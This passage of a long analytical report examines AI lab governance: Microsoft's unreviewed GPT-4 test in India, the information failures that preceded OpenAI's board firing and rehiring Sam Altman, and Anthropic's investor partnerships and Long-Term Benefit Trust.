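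It is not known whether the DSB played any part in this disagreement. Microsoft said in October 2023 that it had used the joint process for GPT-4, but did not say when or for which version. OpenAI's members on the DSB may have agreed to the launch while their colleagues were advising against it. They may also have objected and been overruled, or the warning may have gone from one executive to another without reaching the DSB. If OpenAI had a veto, either it chose not to use it or Microsoft ignored it. It seems more likely that OpenAI could only advise.

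Microsoft says that before the February launch it worked with OpenAI on extensive red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), then had a range of experts attack the finished chatbot over many rounds. Smith wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms together, and that much of this work had no precedent. The company also started with a limited preview so that it could fix problems before more people had access. Its paper for the UK government lists a cap on the length of conversations among the steps it took to manage risk, but Microsoft introduced the cap only after the launch, when Jordi Ribas, who led its search division, explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce "a tone that we did not intend".

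After Roose's exchange with the chatbot, Scott told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott was probably right, and that is a good argument for limited tests outside the lab. But Microsoft had already run one in India, where users found much the same behaviour and reported it to the company in writing more than two months before the launch.

### The accounts of the GPT-4 test

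Most of what people have said publicly about the test falls short of sworn evidence. The main accounts are these:

| Account | Under oath? | What it contains about the test | What it contains about approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2023 | No | Trials in India from late 2020, using "earlier models" | Nothing |
| Microsoft, October 2023 | No | Nothing | The companies had put GPT-4 through the DSB process, at an unstated date |
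| Daniel Kokotajlo, June 2024 | No | Some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing | Microsoft had not tested it properly |
| Microsoft's first reply to Kokotajlo, June 2024 | No | A denial | A denial |
| Rosie Campbell, May 2026 | Yes | Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India | The DSB had not yet reviewed it |

The strongest account comes from Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee who testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. It reached the public through TechCrunch. Two other reports on the same day in court, by Piedmont Exedra and by Business Insider in *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026), cover her testimony but don't mention India. Most of her testimony was about the closure of OpenAI's safety teams, so the omission isn't suspicious, but it means few people outside the courtroom have seen her exact words.

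Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, including when the test took place. Her job was to help prepare the world for very advanced AI, and neither report places her on the DSB, so she may have learned about the test from colleagues. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, but she told the jury that Musk's own AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She had also signed the letter calling for Altman's return after the directors fired him in 2023, because OpenAI's staff might otherwise have ended up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less devoted to safety. Her low opinion of Microsoft may have influenced her testimony, although the India test may have been one of the reasons for that opinion.

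Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, spoke to the New York Times in June 2024 as an organiser of a group of current and former employees. The group accused OpenAI of recklessness and of using harsh exit agreements to keep people quiet. Platformer was unimpressed, and its *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the Bing story was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article. He also worded it cautiously, as something "some employees believed". By itself this would be thin evidence, but it does show that the story was circulating among OpenAI's staff two years before Campbell testified, so Musk's lawyers did not invent it for the trial.

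Microsoft first denied Kokotajlo's claim but later changed its position, so the denial is weak evidence against sworn testimony. Its February 2023 statement doesn't contradict Campbell, because Microsoft could have begun testing earlier models in 2020 and added GPT-4 in 2022. But anyone who read the statement at the time would have thought that India had received only older technology.

Business Insider's coverage of the trial probably merged two events. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that the former director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for an internal safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India". GPT-4 Turbo is a later model, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, a year after the complaints about Sydney. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, also raised the Turbo episode with the nonprofit expert David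 Schizer, and Piedmont Exedra's account of that exchange doesn't mention India. The distinction matters because the Turbo episode concerns what Altman told his colleagues about a model OpenAI was releasing, while in India Microsoft went ahead without a review.

Molo also asked Schizer about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without going through the safety review. Schizer answered, "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem." Schizer had no knowledge of the test himself, so neither Molo's question nor his answer is evidence that Microsoft skipped the review.

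### Whether anybody approved the test

"Approved" can mean that the contract allowed something, that the joint board cleared it, that managers signed it off or that the directors consented. The public accounts deal almost entirely with joint clearance. Campbell testified that Microsoft ran the test without it, and Kokotajlo's complaint also suggests this. Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the DSB can also be true if the review came afterwards, which is the most likely reading of the evidence. In that case, from some point in 2022 or 2023, a Microsoft manager could have truthfully said that the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 while giving the impression that the review came before the test.

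No one in these accounts accuses Microsoft of breaking its contract. Unless its licence required a DSB review, the licence may well have covered a trial in Bing. Microsoft would then have broken a safety procedure it had helped write but stayed within its legal rights.

Somebody at Microsoft must have approved connecting the model to Sydney, but nobody has publicly identified the person. Parakhin's posts show that he knew Sydney was running in several countries, but not that he knew which model it used. Someone at OpenAI had supplied the model, but that is different from agreeing to test it on the public, and no account so far says that an OpenAI executive agreed to that. Neither Campbell nor Kokotajlo has publicly said that OpenAI's directors consented, and Microsoft has not claimed that they did.

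### How much harm it did

The direct harm was probably slight. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk. Gupta had an unpleasant conversation but could close the window. The chatbot was defective, since it insulted people and was wrong about who ran Twitter, but GPT-4 in a search engine could do little beyond producing text.

A DSB review also seems unlikely to have prevented the trouble. The joint review is partly meant to discover what a model can do, but Sydney's main defect was its hostile behavior, which depended heavily on how Microsoft had refined the model and how long people talked to it. Microsoft's product review was better suited to catching this. Yet by February 2023 Microsoft had tested the chatbot at length with OpenAI's help, and it still behaved badly once the public could use it. OpenAI had predicted the problem and Microsoft launched anyway, so Microsoft might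 also have launched despite a warning from the DSB in 2022.

The best reason to take the episode seriously is Campbell's point about making safety processes a habit early. Schizer took a similar view of the later Turbo episode, telling the jury that a board could not accept a skipped review even if the model turned out to be safe. Microsoft exposed people in India to an unreviewed chatbot and then largely wasted what they told it. Its spokesperson said that "insights" from India had helped to shape the new Bing, but the executive in charge had believed that there were no complaints of this kind. This weakens the objection that companies learn by breaking minor rules when little harm is likely, and that a strict review of every experiment would have slowed Microsoft down for little benefit.

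A review would at least have required the teams to state in writing that they were about to deploy GPT-4 in India. People at OpenAI would have read that statement, and could then have asked what the users were reporting or told their own directors that the test was happening.

The DSB was voluntary, and in February 2023 the ethics consultant Reid Blackman argued in the New York Times that such arrangements could not be relied on. Semafor reported that he called it "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect companies to make large financial sacrifices that no law demands. The India test does not fit this argument perfectly, because waiting for a review of a small trial would have required little financial sacrifice from Microsoft. Its engineers may have skipped the DSB just because nobody stopped them. If so, a contract that let OpenAI withhold the model until the review was complete might have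 been enough to prevent this.

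## 2022 to 2024: What OpenAI's board was told, and the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors learned of the India test from an employee, not from Altman. Over the following year they found more reasons to doubt what he told them, and in November 2023 they fired him. He was back in his job within five days. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey reconstructed these events from insiders' accounts for the book *The Optimist*, which the newspaper excerpted in March 2025. Several of the same people later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Musk's lawyers wanted the court to remove Altman, so they asked at length about Altman's honesty. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the testimony is still the best record of who told the directors what.

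### Three enhancements to GPT-4

Altman said the Deployment Safety Board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, asked for the documentation and found only one approval, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* give the same numbers. All three accounts appear to rely on Hagey, so they amount to one source, and none identifies the enhancements.

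Altman may have been mistaken. Chief executives rely on other people for news of reviews, and someone might have told him that all three enhancements were "approved" when managers had signed off on two of them but the DSB had not yet decided. Still, he was wrong about two of the three, which anyone could check in the DSB's papers. He also described the enhancements as "somewhat controversial", so he knew the directors might worry about them. Hearing that a joint body with Microsoft had cleared all three would have given the directors a good reason to stop asking.

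Toner's check worked because the DSB kept records and she thought to ask for them. The same check would not have uncovered the India test, because the DSB never reviewed that test and so had no review records to give her.

Even a genuine approval was limited evidence that a model was safe. Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there was no clear-cut way to test them, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). According to TBPN Digest, she and fellow director Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, were frustrated that they lacked the technical knowledge to judge the models' risks themselves. They wanted to add an AI safety expert to OpenAI's board, but Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked the candidates, and the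 board was deadlocked for a year over whom to choose.

### GPT-4 Turbo

The other disputed approval concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. In a video deposition that the jury watched in May 2026, Mira Murati claimed that Altman had wrongly cited the legal department as a reason to skip the DSB. She answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth.

According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Murati then went to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the DSB. Peters doesn't name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. A section of Ilya Sutskever's memo to the directors is titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", and OpenAI's lawyer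 called it "the Turbo matter" when she questioned him about it.

According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati's testimony contradicts the first claim and supports the second. Mowshowitz also writes as though OpenAI had decided not to send the model to the DSB, but he was summarising Hagey's extract a year before the jury heard Murati. Of the three, only Murati had first-hand knowledge, and given the rest of her testimony, she had no obvious wish to protect Altman. She did have some reason to present herself as careful, and the reports of her evidence don't make clear whether the DSB finished its review before the launch. A dated DSB record would settle the matter. Without one, it is more likely than not that GPT-4 Turbo had its review and that Molo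 was wrong on that point.

Altman could have made a reasonable case for skipping the review, since a cheaper version of a model that the DSB had already examined might not have crossed a new capability threshold. Even Mowshowitz, a severe critic of Altman, thought that skipping it was "not crazy". Murati could have argued with this if Altman had offered it as his own opinion, but he attributed the decision to the lawyers, which made it sound settled. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI's head lawyer denied having said the review could be skipped. Altman may have misunderstood a casual remark, but Murati didn't think so.

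She could settle the question by asking a colleague. A director would first have had to know that the question existed, and then ask an executive about it without the chief executive's knowledge.

### How the directors heard about ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Microsoft's chatbot was insulting people in India. Toner testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* describes this as her example of a wider pattern of secrecy. Fortune (2024) reported that she had told the same story on a podcast two years earlier and accused Altman of withholding information and "in some cases outright lying to the board".

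Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that Zilis works for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and is the mother of four of his children. Her testimony alone would be weak evidence against Altman, but McCauley, who has no such connection to Musk, also complained that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch.

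OpenAI had a partial excuse. It presented ChatGPT as a research preview, developers could already use similar models, and few people at the company expected it to become so popular. Managers don't normally consult a board about minor products. But the managers whom the board was supposed to oversee were the ones who decided that ChatGPT was minor, and the directors could not disagree in time.

The directors also felt ill-informed about matters other than safety. They were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invests in other companies. He testified that he had never received money from it. He said he had held the position temporarily because he was the only executive without equity in OpenAI, and the arrangement would have had tax consequences for anyone else (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s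 battle*). This reasonably explains why he owned the fund, but not why the directors hadn't known.

### Sutskever's memo

By the autumn of 2023 three directors friendly to Altman had left without being replaced. The board's six remaining members were three OpenAI employees, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and three outside directors: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was not "obviously friendly" with Altman.

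In October 2023 Toner published an article that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board. McCauley had said nothing of the kind, and Hagey considered this the most egregious of Altman's lies, according to Mowshowitz. Sutskever thought the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he supported Toner's removal. So he can't have turned against Altman just because he was on Toner's side.

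The three outside directors asked Sutskever to collect evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. Sutskever believed the directors should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

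Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, spent much of her time in the deposition establishing how little Sutskever had checked. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. He had written that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. He also had not asked Brockman about a claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. The memo recommended that the directors talk to certain employees, but Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had.

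Eddy also asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and Sutskever did not know. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but later realised he had only heard about it from others. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

These are serious weaknesses in a document that directors used to dismiss a chief executive. The stories about Y Combinator and Stripe were gossip, and the directors should have ignored them unless somebody could confirm them. The complaints about Altman's dealings with Murati are better evidence, because she was there and repeated the main ones under oath. According to Harrison Dupré, when Murati was asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, she paused for a long time and replied, "Not always." She also agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against each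 other.

Sutskever had a financial reason to be gentle with OpenAI. He still held a stake in the company, its value had risen since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. This might be a reason to give his admissions about the memo slightly less weight, and it is a reason to give more weight to his refusal to withdraw the main accusation.

Relying on Murati had another disadvantage. She reported to Altman, so the directors could not explain their decision fully without exposing her.

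### Four directors fire Altman

On 16 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They announced the decision in a public statement the next day. In it they accused Altman, without giving an example, of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said had made it harder for the board to do its job.

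Altman testified that the directors told him nothing more in private. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop. Toner acknowledged in her testimony that they had not let Altman or Brockman give their side or looked at their personnel files. They had not consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers, according to Field and Lopatto (2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Toner said the dismissal resulted from "a pattern of behavior" that included resistance to the board's oversight, rather than from any single act (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

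The directors had some reason for secrecy before the firing, since they thought Altman would use any warning to save himself, but their secrecy after it is harder to justify. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Mowshowitz thinks the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, and adds that they didn't even tell her why they had fired Altman.

Murati's messages cast doubt on this last point. Early on the Monday after the firing, she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Yet she testified that they had not been transparent and had not "followed a process that could be trusted". Perhaps she knew the individual complaints, many of which she had supplied, but did not think they justified firing him. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations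 with the directors had been a significant factor in the firing. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that her own choice would help decide it.

The three enhancements would have made a good public example of Altman's lack of candor. Any employee could have understood that he told the board about three safety approvals when there was only one, and the directors could have explained this without mentioning Murati. Hagey's account of the episode did not appear until 2025. In November 2023 the staff had to guess what Altman had not been candid about, and many guessed that it was minor.

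### How staff, investors and Microsoft brought him back

Murati and other executives soon told the directors that the whole executive team would quit unless the board explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. By Monday, more than 750 of OpenAI's about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Murati's name was first, and Sutskever signed too. He said he had changed his mind to save the company from destruction.

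The employees had various motives. Some were loyal to Altman or angry at the lack of an explanation. Others, such as Rosie Campbell, did not want the staff to end up at Microsoft. Money must have mattered as well. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* notes that the firing came when investors were about to buy shares from OpenAI's staff through an organised sale called a tender offer. The sale would not go ahead if OpenAI collapsed.

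Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. Satya Nadella offered all of them jobs, and Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Without that offer, hundreds of people would have had to find other jobs or raise billions of dollars for a new lab. Nadella testified that he was worried about Altman and Brockman starting a competitor. He said he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology", whether at OpenAI or at Microsoft.

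Microsoft was also involved in the argument over who should sit on OpenAI's board. In one of 78 texts that Altman and Murati exchanged over 14 hours, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it "doesn't work" and that they needed to prepare for a "plan b". Altman was a party to the dispute, but he had little reason to mislead Murati about this. Field also reports that Murati told Altman she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", and later told Microsoft's Kevin Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". Her messages with Nadella show that Murati, whom the directors had chosen to run OpenAI, was asking Microsoft for help against them. She sent most of those messages, so they are not evidence that Nadella was directing her.

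By then the directors had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday after the firing, they had also talked with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put those leaders in charge of OpenAI. He said he was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He didn't know which side had suggested it. Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Anthropic could have supplied experienced managers, but a merger would not by itself have kept OpenAI's staff from leaving for Microsoft.

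OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent. Remarks of this kind appalled many employees, but she was right that a nonprofit director doesn't have to keep a company alive at any cost. Her answer was weaker as a practical argument, because if the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would probably have continued the same research there with no nonprofit board above them.

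Altman returned on the fifth day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Toner later told the press that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her during the dispute, which she considered an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Campbell testified that she was concerned that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

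In June 2026, Murati defended her part in the reversal at a Bloomberg conference. She said she had acted quickly because she realised the firing could be catastrophic, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't (凤凰网科技, 2026, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*).

### Microsoft's observer seat

Microsoft learned from the firing that OpenAI's board could endanger its investment without warning. In the settlement after Altman's return, Microsoft received a board observer seat, which would have made it much harder for the directors to plan another surprise dismissal.

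Microsoft gave up the seat about eight months later, saying that the new board had made significant progress and that Microsoft was confident in OpenAI's direction. Scrutiny from competition authorities gave it a second reason to leave, since an observer seat with no power was not worth a long argument about whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

Neither company has publicised any term of the settlement that required Microsoft to notify OpenAI's directors before it tested an unreleased model, or that entitled the directors to see the DSB's decisions. The observer seat gave Microsoft more information about the board, but one of the complaints that had led to the firing was that the board lacked information about a Microsoft test.

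### The outside law firm's review

A committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the firing.

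OpenAI relied on this last finding when Toner gave her podcast interview. Taylor, by then the chair, said he was disappointed that she was still revisiting the subject and pointed to WilmerHale's conclusions. The finding is consistent with Toner's testimony that the issue was Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, which is not a claim that any OpenAI product was unsafe. The directors could think GPT-4 was safe enough and still object when Altman gave them a false account of who had reviewed it.

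The summary omitted the three enhancements, GPT-4 Turbo and India, so readers could not tell whether WilmerHale had confirmed or rejected the directors' complaints. Zilis testified that her main concern was the public never hearing what had really happened. Sutskever saw no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. When Eddy asked about the integrity of the investigation itself, Sutskever said he was too far removed from it to judge.

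### Altman's and Murati's answers

Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Molo read him a list of people who had called him dishonest, including the founders of Anthropic, until the judge asked Molo to move on. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, the questions also covered old criticisms from other parts of his career, which had little to do with safety reviews. Altman testified that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the old board. He said he could have had an easier life at Microsoft but returned to OpenAI because he cared about the mission and the people. When The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in him, he said they would be better placed to answer.

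The Turbo conversation and the claim about the enhancements could have been "misunderstandings". That explanation is less convincing for McCauley's supposed wish to remove Toner, because McCauley says she never said anything like it. Altman's reported answers deal with his character in general and don't explain where he got the idea that the DSB had approved all three enhancements. If a colleague had told him so, naming that colleague would have been a much stronger defence.

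Murati's testimony was more favourable to Altman than many headlines suggested. She said her criticism of him was "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. A list of complaints she wrote in September 2022 supports this. She objected to "constant panic" and changing priorities, and she asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly rather than let her hear them from others. She also testified that the problems continued after his return, when he delayed decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

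Other reports suggest that Murati had wider doubts. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, cites an Atlantic article in which Karen Hao reported that Murati told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Sutskever reportedly said much the same. Murati now runs a competing lab, which would give her a motive to exaggerate her worries about OpenAI, but on the stand she played them down.

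Her two positions are compatible. Even if she didn't believe Altman was careless about safety, she could think that a chief executive who told people different things was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI. Management and safety are also hard to separate in the Turbo episode. Altman's statement about the lawyers was a management problem, but if she had believed it, Turbo would have gone without a safety review.

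### Why the dismissal did not hold

There is enough evidence to conclude that Altman gave his colleagues and directors false information more than once. It is less certain that he always knew it was false, because the case rests heavily on Murati, Sutskever and the directors who fired him. They had all fallen out with him to some degree, but they differ so much about the firing that they are unlikely to have coordinated their stories.

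A more honest chief executive would have told the board about ChatGPT and given it the right number of approvals, but he might still have failed to tell it about the test in India. Microsoft ran that test, and Altman could have learned of it late or not at all. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he failed to inform the directors, but it is unclear when he knew. Even with an honest chief executive, directors therefore need another source of information about tests that a partner runs.

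OpenAI's directors had no staff to investigate for them and no routine reports from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). McCauley testified that they lacked confidence that "the information being conveyed to us" allowed them to make informed decisions. For information, they depended on Toner asking for papers, an employee mentioning a test, and two executives with grievances. If the DSB had sent each decision straight to the directors, they would have known about the missing approvals without having to catch Altman in an error. If they had also had their own investigator, they could have interviewed Kwon and the others before acting, and would have had a stronger case to present to the staff.

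Microsoft offered OpenAI's staff jobs and helped Altman negotiate his return, but that alone does not make it responsible for everything that followed the firing. During the crisis, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He explained in court that "below" meant computing power, "above" meant Microsoft's own products and "around" meant access for developers. He said he was reassuring customers who feared that everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared. Zilis heard the same words as a description of complete control and called them "terrifying". Both readings make sense, because Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI. That could reassure customers, but it also meant the directors could not threaten Microsoft with OpenAI's collapse.

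Microsoft was only part of the reason the staff turned against the board. By Nadella's account, people had started leaving before he made his offer. The directors had also given staff no good reason to stay. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI could easily have continued under another chief executive if events had gone differently and Altman had not threatened to destroy the company. "Easily" seems too strong, given the tender offer and the number of people who signed the letter. Still, if the directors had published two or three documented examples on the first day and secured Murati's support in advance, far fewer people might have signed, and Microsoft would have had less reason to side with Altman.

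The board could have fixed its lack of information fairly cheaply by hiring a small staff and asking for the DSB's records. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft was much harder to change, because in 2023 the company had no other supplier of computing power on Microsoft's scale. Even a well-informed board would have had to consider that Microsoft could hire the people the board was trying to govern.

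## 2023 to 2026: Other partnerships, and how competition authorities judged control

Anthropic never depended on one partner as heavily as OpenAI depended on Microsoft. In 2023 it took money from both Google and Amazon, which compete to sell cloud services, so it could turn to either if it fell out with the other. It gave neither company a seat on its board and let a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose a growing number of its directors. Competition authorities in the US and Europe were examining both labs' partnerships, and their work is the closest thing to an independent judgement of how much power the partners have.

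### The investments in Anthropic

Google invested $550 million in Anthropic in early 2023 and agreed that October to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon promised $4 billion in 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024. Anthropic in turn agreed to spend billions of dollars on each investor's cloud services. Microsoft made a similar deal in late 2025. The early figures for Amazon and Google come from press reports that FTC staff collected, and the 2026 spending commitments come from Anthropic's stock market filing.

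| Partner | Investment up to January 2025 | Later promises | Anthropic's first spending commitment | Commitment in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8 billion | Up to $25 billion | At least $4 billion | At least $110.0 billion |
| Google | $2.55 billion | Up to $40 billion | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft | None | $5 billion | $30 billion | At least $44.9 billion |

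Fortune (2026) reported that Google later promised $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion that depends on milestones. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by the investment platform Augment, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, but this figure is less reliable because of its source.

Anthropic now owes Amazon and Google a combined total of at least $231.3 billion, about three times the maximum they have promised to invest. Its first commitments to them came to about $7 billion. Some of the newer contracts probably run much longer than the five years of the first Amazon deal, so the yearly amount owed has grown less than the total. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) values Anthropic's future leases of computing and infrastructure at $417 billion, less than half of the $900.9 billion in obligations that EconoTimes reported. The $417 billion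 figure probably excludes purchases.

Google owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic, and its contract limits it to 15 per cent. Amazon does not disclose its share, part of which consists of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. In June 2026 Fortune cited estimates that put Amazon's share in the mid-to-high teens of per cent. It also reported that Amazon had booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of the year, mostly because investors had valued the lab more highly. A partner with gains this large has reason to want new products quickly and to avoid a scandal.

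Nvidia, which designs most of the chips labs use for training, committed $10 billion to Anthropic, and Microsoft committed $5 billion. Anthropic agreed at the same time to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The deal made Microsoft a partner of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon also became a partner of both when it later invested in OpenAI.

Anthropic needs its partners' money much less than OpenAI needed Microsoft's in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. Other shareholders sold a few of the shares, and Anthropic's own part was worth about $79 billion before fees, based on figures it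 published (Anthropic, 2026). That is slightly more than Amazon and Google together have ever promised it. But very few companies can supply computing on the scale Anthropic needs, so its directors could turn down a partner's money far more easily than they could replace the partner's data centres.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors

Anthropic did not think that being a public benefit corporation was enough, because the law lets directors consider the public but does not make them answer to it. The company therefore set up the Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial stake. The trustees hold Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets them elect and remove some directors.

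The Trust gained this power in stages. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, four of them the Trust's, and no director represented a partner. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who held the seats, largely from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that defines its classes of shares. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and apparently Chris Liddell, a former White House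 official. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

While the seat was vacant, the Trust's three directors could only tie with the other three. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have won a vote that every director chosen by the Trust opposed. There is no sign that this happened, but for about five months the Trust controlled a majority of the seats without having a majority of the votes. The trustees could have solved the problem by filling the seat.

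Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This fairly describes its members, though trustees don't have to examine models themselves if they choose directors who will make sure somebody does.

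The directors' safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan runs a company that must test its products on volunteers, with a regulator's permission, before selling them.

### Who can change the Trust's terms

Anthropic's founders have far more power over the Trust than the company's partners do. Anthropic's prospectus describes a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds that share. Employees receive another class of stock that carries votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

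Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. As loops points out, the certificate of incorporation in force before the share sale gave shareholders no way to override the Trust. It also required the Trust's consent to turn Class T stock into ordinary shares. The power to dissolve the Trust must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026. An earlier forum post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, also concluded that most of the stockholders' power lay in that agreement.

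According to the prospectus, the Trust's Class T stock has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, apart from electing and removing directors. If the trustees dislike a decision, they have to persuade their directors or replace them. Some accounts overstate this power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German, describes the Trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions, but the prospectus is a better source.

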